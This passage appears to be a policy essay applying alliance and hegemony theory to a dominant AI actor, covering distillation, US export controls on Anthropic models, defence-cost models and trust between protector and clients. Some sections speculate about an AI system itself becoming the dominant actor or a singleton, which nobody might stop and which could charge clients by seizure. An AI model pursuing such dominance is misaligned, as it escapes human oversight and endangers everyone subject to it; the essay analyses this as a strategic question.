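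In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All of these sources have a stake in the question, and the public evidence doesn't show how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

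This is free-riding in a loose sense, because the followers gain from research that someone else funded. But they use the answers to compete with the company that sold them, rather than leaving a shared defence to an ally, so the case fits Gilpin's argument about skills spreading to rivals better than Olson and Zeckhauser's argument about allies. It could also raise the leader's costs even if no ally free-rides, because the leader would have to spend more to stay ahead.

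### A government can shut the gate

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. eWeek reported that Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 worldwide. Access returned on 1 July. In October, a Lawfare analysis described the administration's new arrangements for AI models as a licensing system in practice.

Days earlier, Anthropic had told Glasswing users they could upgrade to Mythos 5. Any partner that had moved its work to the new model presumably lost its best tool for almost three weeks, although it had broken no rules and missed no payments. An organisation outside the United States therefore depends on a decision in Washington as well as Anthropic's approval.

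Withdrawing American troops from Europe takes months and might encourage an attack on territory the United States wants to protect. The government cut off the models with one order and could restore them as easily. A threat to withdraw AI access may therefore be more believable than a threat to leave NATO, though using it often would encourage customers to find a second supplier. The order could not undo the repairs that earlier scans had made possible, and those repairs protect a library without the model until someone finds another flaw in it.

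The government can also depend on the company. Babu reports that the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and repair flaws across the US government even as it hurried to stop relying on Anthropic.

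## Would a dominant AI actor face the same costs?

A dominant AI actor would have capabilities far beyond everyone else's, and nobody is in that position yet. Anthropic, for example, has competitors, and the US government can overrule it. Whether a dominant actor would end up paying for other people's security depends partly on what kind of actor it is.

### A state, a company or an AI system

Most writers on AI dominance have a state in mind, usually the United States. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models when a lead in AI fades and when it compounds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival states to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

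Fewer works consider a company as the dominant actor. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* treats the leading AI firms as geopolitical actors that could cut off weaker states in a dispute, for example over taxes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is mainly about countries, but an appendix addresses the same question for a single firm.

The classic discussion of an AI system acting for itself is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?*, which considers a world with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be an AI. The LessWrong essay *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* is about companies and governments, but one reader replied that after a fast transition to superintelligence, the dominant entity probably wouldn't be human.

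None of these works covers how a dominant AI actor and the parties it protected would divide the cost. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, comes closest. They expect governments and companies to underinvest in making AI safe, because each can benefit from the others' work, but say a leading state might pay for it alone if its own benefit were large enough. However, making AI systems safe is a different service from defending clients against attackers. Applying alliance theory to a dominant AI actor therefore extends it to a case that the people who developed it never considered.

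The three kinds of actor would pay for security, and charge for it, in different ways.

| | State | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it might protect others | Its trade, territory and influence | Revenue and reputation | Depends on its goals |
| Where the money comes from | Taxes | Customers and investors | Whatever it owns or controls |
| How it could charge | Tariffs, bases, sites for data centres | Fees | Fees or seizure |
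| Who could stop it | Voters and rival states | Its government, investors and competitors | Perhaps nobody |

### How much it wants order

In the economic model of alliances, the ally that values shared defence most pays most of the bill. A state that led in AI would probably have a very large economy to protect. Its companies would also share software and networks with its client states, so an attacker could get into their systems through a client. These are both reasons to expect the leading state to overpay, as the United States did in NATO.

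A leader in AI may need its clients less as its lead grows. Leicht warns in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that countries which try to build their own second-best AI industries would have very little to offer the countries with the best AI. If the leader lost interest in their fate, it would stop paying for their defence, which would end their free-riding but also put them in more danger.

An AI system's economic size is a poor guide to how much it would pay for order. A system that cared only about its own computers could leave everyone else undefended, while one that cared about people might willingly pay the whole cost.

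Even rivals want some kinds of order. Hendrycks and his co-authors think every state wants to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. They propose tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that contain trained models, and blocking malicious users. A rival such as China would have its own reasons to do some of that work, so the leader might not have to pay for all of it.

### Who it can exclude, charge or abandon

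The owner of an AI model can refuse others access. Leicht recounts that Project Glasswing's first list of users included no foreign firms or governments, and that Washington objected when Anthropic wanted to add more users, partly because of a shortage of computing power. The shortage makes access less like a club good, because when the computers are fully booked, a scan for a German hospital delays one for an American bank.

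Other countries can benefit from the leader's AI even when they aren't allowed to use it. If the leader uses it to break up a gang of hackers, everyone the gang would have robbed is safer, including people who paid nothing.

Leicht suggests that clients offer land, electricity, funding and political tolerance for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the best models. This would be an AI version of host-nation support. A country without spare electricity would need to offer something else, but some clients would have real bargaining power. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of US GDP, while power grids, permits and political opposition limit where they can build at home.

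How much the leader can charge also depends on competition. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) urges the United States to become the world's default supplier before China can offer a credible alternative. A supplier facing such competition may offer discounts to keep its clients, as the Soviet Union did with oil.

A dominant AI actor can withdraw access to its systems more easily than a military power can withdraw an army. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models but kept the power to restrict foreign access again. Clients can see this risk too, and A.J. Bhadelia of the AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American systems where possible and "build around what we can't". A client that keeps its own defences because it doubts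 its supplier is not free-riding, but it also pays for things its supplier already has.

The leader could remove that doubt. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes special chips on which another state could run the leader's model privately and permanently, without seeing how it works. The client would no longer fear losing access to the model, but the leader would have no way to cut it off for not paying.

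### What one more client costs

Copying a program costs almost nothing, so protecting the thousandth client might cost much less than protecting the first. But each client gives attackers another target. Game theorists study this problem with the *Colonel Blotto game*, in which two sides divide limited budgets among several targets and whichever side spends more on a target wins it.

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) covers the case where a defender must hold every target. The defender does as badly as if the attacker's budget were multiplied by the number of targets, because the attacker can concentrate on one target while the defender has to guard them all. The table applies this rule to a defender with 100 units and an attacker with 10, using a common version of the game in which each side may vary its spending as long as it stays within budget on average.

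| Clients | Chance of holding all of them with 100 units | Units needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100 |
| 5 | 75% | 500 |
| 10 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 25% | 2,000 |

Here every new client requires as much additional defence as the first. The table assumes that losing one client means losing everything, as when an attacker can move from one computer to the whole network. If each loss stays separate, the same 100 units protect 95% of the clients on average, however many there are, because the attacker also has to choose where to strike. If the defence is a program that works equally well everywhere, the defender doesn't have to divide it, so the 100 units protect 20 connected clients as well as they protect one.

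So the cost of the twentieth client could be 100 units or nothing, depending on how the clients are connected and how much of their protection is software. In practice, protection is only partly software, because each client still has to install the repairs.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) mathematically models attacks on firms that rely on AI agents. In the model, a system becomes an attractive target once enough firms run identical copies of it. Dividing the firms into sealed compartments can limit the damage. If 100 firms are split evenly into ten compartments, an attack that starts in two of them can reach at most 20 firms. But compartments make it harder to run one system for everybody, which was the source of the saving.

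### Best effort or weakest member

Blomquist and colleagues apply the aggregation rules from the theory of public goods to AI safety. A new method for proving that a program behaves as intended would be a best-shot good, because one developer could discover it and everyone could use it. A dominant AI actor might pay the entire cost of such a discovery, but additional users wouldn't raise that cost.

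Watching for dangerous AI projects is closer to a weakest-link problem, since a project in the least careful country could harm all the others. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) makes a similar point about networks of AI agents, where good behaviour by the biggest firms isn't enough if attackers can use the smallest. The dominant actor would then have to pay for improvements in the least careful countries or force those countries to improve.

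It is not always obvious who is free-riding, because an AI developer may create the capability that its clients need protection from, whereas no NATO member built the Soviet army. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety everyone's duty could let the leading developers escape responsibility for their own systems. If a company releases a model that makes hacking easier and then helps hospitals defend themselves, part of what it spends on that defense is a cost of its own product, and a hospital that declines to share that part is not free-riding.

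### Whether rivals catch up

Gilpin expected skills to spread from a dominant power to its rivals. In Forethought's essay, this spread is also the main objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. When OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model in 2024, the announcement alone made similar systems easier to copy. To stop the copying, a government would have to block its own companies from selling profitably abroad. Forethought doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do that, unless a small group seized power or a bloc of allies acted together against authoritarian states.

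Copying the leader doesn't always close the gap. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares the leading economies to cyclists who reach a downhill stretch first and pull further ahead in distance, even though the lag in time stays the same. If a follower is always two years behind, its economy is about 6% smaller than the leader's when both grow by 3% a year, and 41% smaller when both grow by 30%.

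The leader's advantage over its rivals may matter less for security than for wealth. An attacker doesn't need to match the leader's AI to break into a client that still runs five-year-old software, so the leader could stay far ahead of its rivals and still find its clients hard to defend.

Sytsma ran thousands of 20-year simulations of a leader and a follower. The gap eventually closed in about a fifth of them. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment adjusted. To get that far ahead, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower each year.

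These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions, so they are not forecasts. Almost all of the extreme cases included AI that accelerates its own improvement, and Sytsma chose a range for this effect that made it positive in more than 60% of runs. The model also leaves out alliances, in which followers might catch up faster by sharing what they have learned.

Rivals could also attack the leader's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A leader that feared this would have to guard its own computers before it protected anyone else's. The LessWrong essay on escape velocity suggests that speed would decide the outcome. Napoleon's France succeeded while it moved faster than its enemies could unite, but failed once they had time to form a coalition. On this view, a transition to superintelligence that took ten years would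 leave the leader facing far more opposition than one that took a few months.

### Growth and the size of the burden

An AI leader's income might grow much faster than any earlier great power's. Suppose it earns 100 in the first year and spends 5 on protecting others, and the cost of that protection grows by 10% a year. The table shows its position ten years later.

| Income growth per year | Income | Cost of protection | Burden | Income left over |
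|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 134 | 13 | 9.7% | 121 |
| 10% | 259 | 13 | 5.0% | 246 |
| 30% | 1,379 | 13 | 0.9% | 1,366 |

The cost is the same in every row. With 3% growth, the share of income spent on protection nearly doubles, and with 30% growth it falls by four-fifths. Even the slow-growing protector has more left after paying for protection than the 95 it started with. That remainder would start to shrink after about 28 years, and protection would cost all of its income after about 46. The share can rise for a long time before the actor becomes poorer, though a rival without these costs could overtake it sooner.

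This example's weak point is that it treats protection costs and income as independent. The technology that made the leader rich could also help attackers, and a richer world has more to steal. If protection costs grew by 40% a year while income grew by 30%, the burden would rise from 5% of income to about 10.5% in ten years.

AI might also weaken some of Gilpin's other reasons for decline. Machines don't need wages, though they do need chips and electricity. Voters in a rich state would still want pensions and hospitals, but an AI system with no voters could reinvest nearly everything.

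A burden can also be extremely unequal and still very light. Suppose a leader's income is 100 times the combined income of its clients, and their security costs a tenth of what they earn. If the leader pays for all of it, it spends 0.1% of its income. The leader could reasonably complain that this is unfair, but it would not be in danger of decline. If its main enemy is nearly as rich as it is, however, the cost of protection depends more on the enemy's income than on the clients'.

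Companies are further from this position than states. Forethought's appendix describes a firm that has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines. If that capital doubled every month for nine months, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. The essay's author originally thought growth that fast was unlikely and expected capital to take about a year to double after human-level AI, but a later note calls the faster case more plausible. Without such growth, a company would have to recover the cost of protection from its customers like any other business.

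### How the old limit could return

Cheap AI could increase the total cost by finding more work than people can do. Suppose a protector spends $80 finding flaws in a client's software and $20 repairing them. AI then cuts the cost of finding each flaw by 90%, but it finds five times as many. Finding them now costs $40 and repairing them, which still takes people, costs $100, so the total rises from $100 to $140. Glasswing has already created a backlog of repairs for open-source maintainers. If clients leave the repairs to the protector, it pays the whole increase.

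The clients may also neglect their own defences. The study of financial AI agents proves that firms invest too little in prevention when an attack on one can spread to others. Suppose a safeguard costs a firm $10,000 and reduces expected losses by $6,000 for the firm and $12,000 for its trading partners. The firm would lose $4,000 by buying the safeguard, but a subsidy of slightly more than that would persuade it to do so.

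If the protector also promises to compensate the firm for most of the damage from an attack, the safeguard might save the firm only $2,000. The subsidy would then have to rise above $8,000, double what it would take to get the firm to protect itself without the promise.

If rivals also copy the leader's tools, attacks become more frequent just as the clients become more careless. The leader can't easily abandon them, because its own networks are connected to theirs. This version of the argument fits Gilpin better than NATO's record does, since costs would rise year after year and free-riding would help drive them up. But it depends on people remaining the bottleneck in repairs.

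### How an AI protector could escape it

If AI also cut the cost of each repair by nine-tenths, the bill in the example would be $50, half the original amount. The protector could then afford to find and fix all the flaws, even with five times as many. A hospital may still need to replace old equipment by hand or test a change before relying on it, so not every repair would become this cheap.

A dominant actor could also set conditions that earlier hegemons couldn't enforce. It might connect to a client's systems only after automatically checking that they are up to date. Clients that refused would lose the connection, without any need for military force. This would turn a weakest-link problem into something closer to a club with entry requirements.

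Coordination might also be easier for a dominant AI actor. A reader of the LessWrong essay argued that copies of one AI can work together much better than people or AIs from different companies can. Large organisations have usually become harder to manage as they grew, and such copies might avoid some of that difficulty. Bostrom warns, however, that some kinds of singleton would be substantially burdened by extra layers of bureaucracy. Nobody has run an organisation of AI copies large enough to settle this.

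At the extreme, a dominant actor could force its clients to pay. That could be dangerous, since many of the AI "kings" in Borah's laboratory game emptied the pool they depended on. An actor rich enough to compel everyone might also have little use for what they could pay. If its clients together earned a hundredth of its income, taxing them would hardly be worth the resentment.

This case is strongest for services that are almost entirely software, such as detecting fraud or finding flaws in code. It is weaker for defending borders and shipping, where the protector still needs things it can't copy.

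### Whether clients would accept the protection

A client has to trust that its protector won't leave and also that it won't take over. Patell and Guest study the second problem as it applies to adversaries, but much of their reasoning should also apply to clients. One difficulty they identify is that a promise made today has to hold after the leader has become far more powerful. Another is that the people who made it may by then have changed their minds or left office.

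Spending money to look harmless doesn't help much. Suppose a government could gain 500 by dominating others. It would spend 50 on gestures of goodwill until it was strong enough to dominate them, so the gestures don't distinguish it from a government that means what it says. A deposit that it loses only if it breaks its promise works better, but the deposit would have to be worth more than 500.

Patell and Guest suggest that computing power might serve as the deposit. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This would fit well with Leicht's proposal, because a client could host a data centre in exchange for access, and the same data centre could serve as the deposit.

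The deposit may constrain the leader less as the leader's income grows. If that income grew 30% a year, a deposit worth 10% of it today would be worth about 0.7% of it in ten years. Patell and Guest mention deposits that increase over time, or deposits of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. They also admit that a sufficiently powerful state might take its chips back by force.

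One proposal is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A similar limit would be hard to build into computer security tools, because a tool that finds a client's weaknesses also gives the protector a list of them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses technical guarantees that one state's AI work won't threaten another's sovereignty, for example by undermining its nuclear deterrent. The necessary chips may take several years to develop.

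Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is very difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, and easier if they are unsure. Even a small risk can matter to a client. If protection is worth 30 a year to it and domination would mean a loss of 500, it should accept only if it thinks the protection raises the yearly risk of domination by less than 6 percentage points. A client that would face the same risk anyway loses nothing by accepting.

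A dominant state might also have to compensate its rivals for accepting its dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer its adversaries noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept limits on the spread of AI. This arrangement would be close to the opposite of tribute and would add to the leader's costs.

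Whether a company can keep its promises also depends on its own government, as the export controls of June 2026 showed. Segal recalls that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk even while the American military was using the company's Claude model to support operations in Iran.

If one AI system were in charge of everything, its clients would have nobody else to turn to. Bostrom points out that when one state among many fails, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene and better-run countries can serve as examples. None of these remedies would exist under a bad singleton.

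Most countries may have to accept some dependence. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, argues that only the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every part of the AI supply chain. Other countries may still reject some terms. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the rules for controlling advanced AI, "rather than having something that gets imposed", and a European Commission spokesman ruled out negotiating over the EU's own laws.

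The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) favors middle-sized countries pooling their resources to build advanced AI together. They would have a say in how it was used, but each country would have a reason to let the others pay for the computers.
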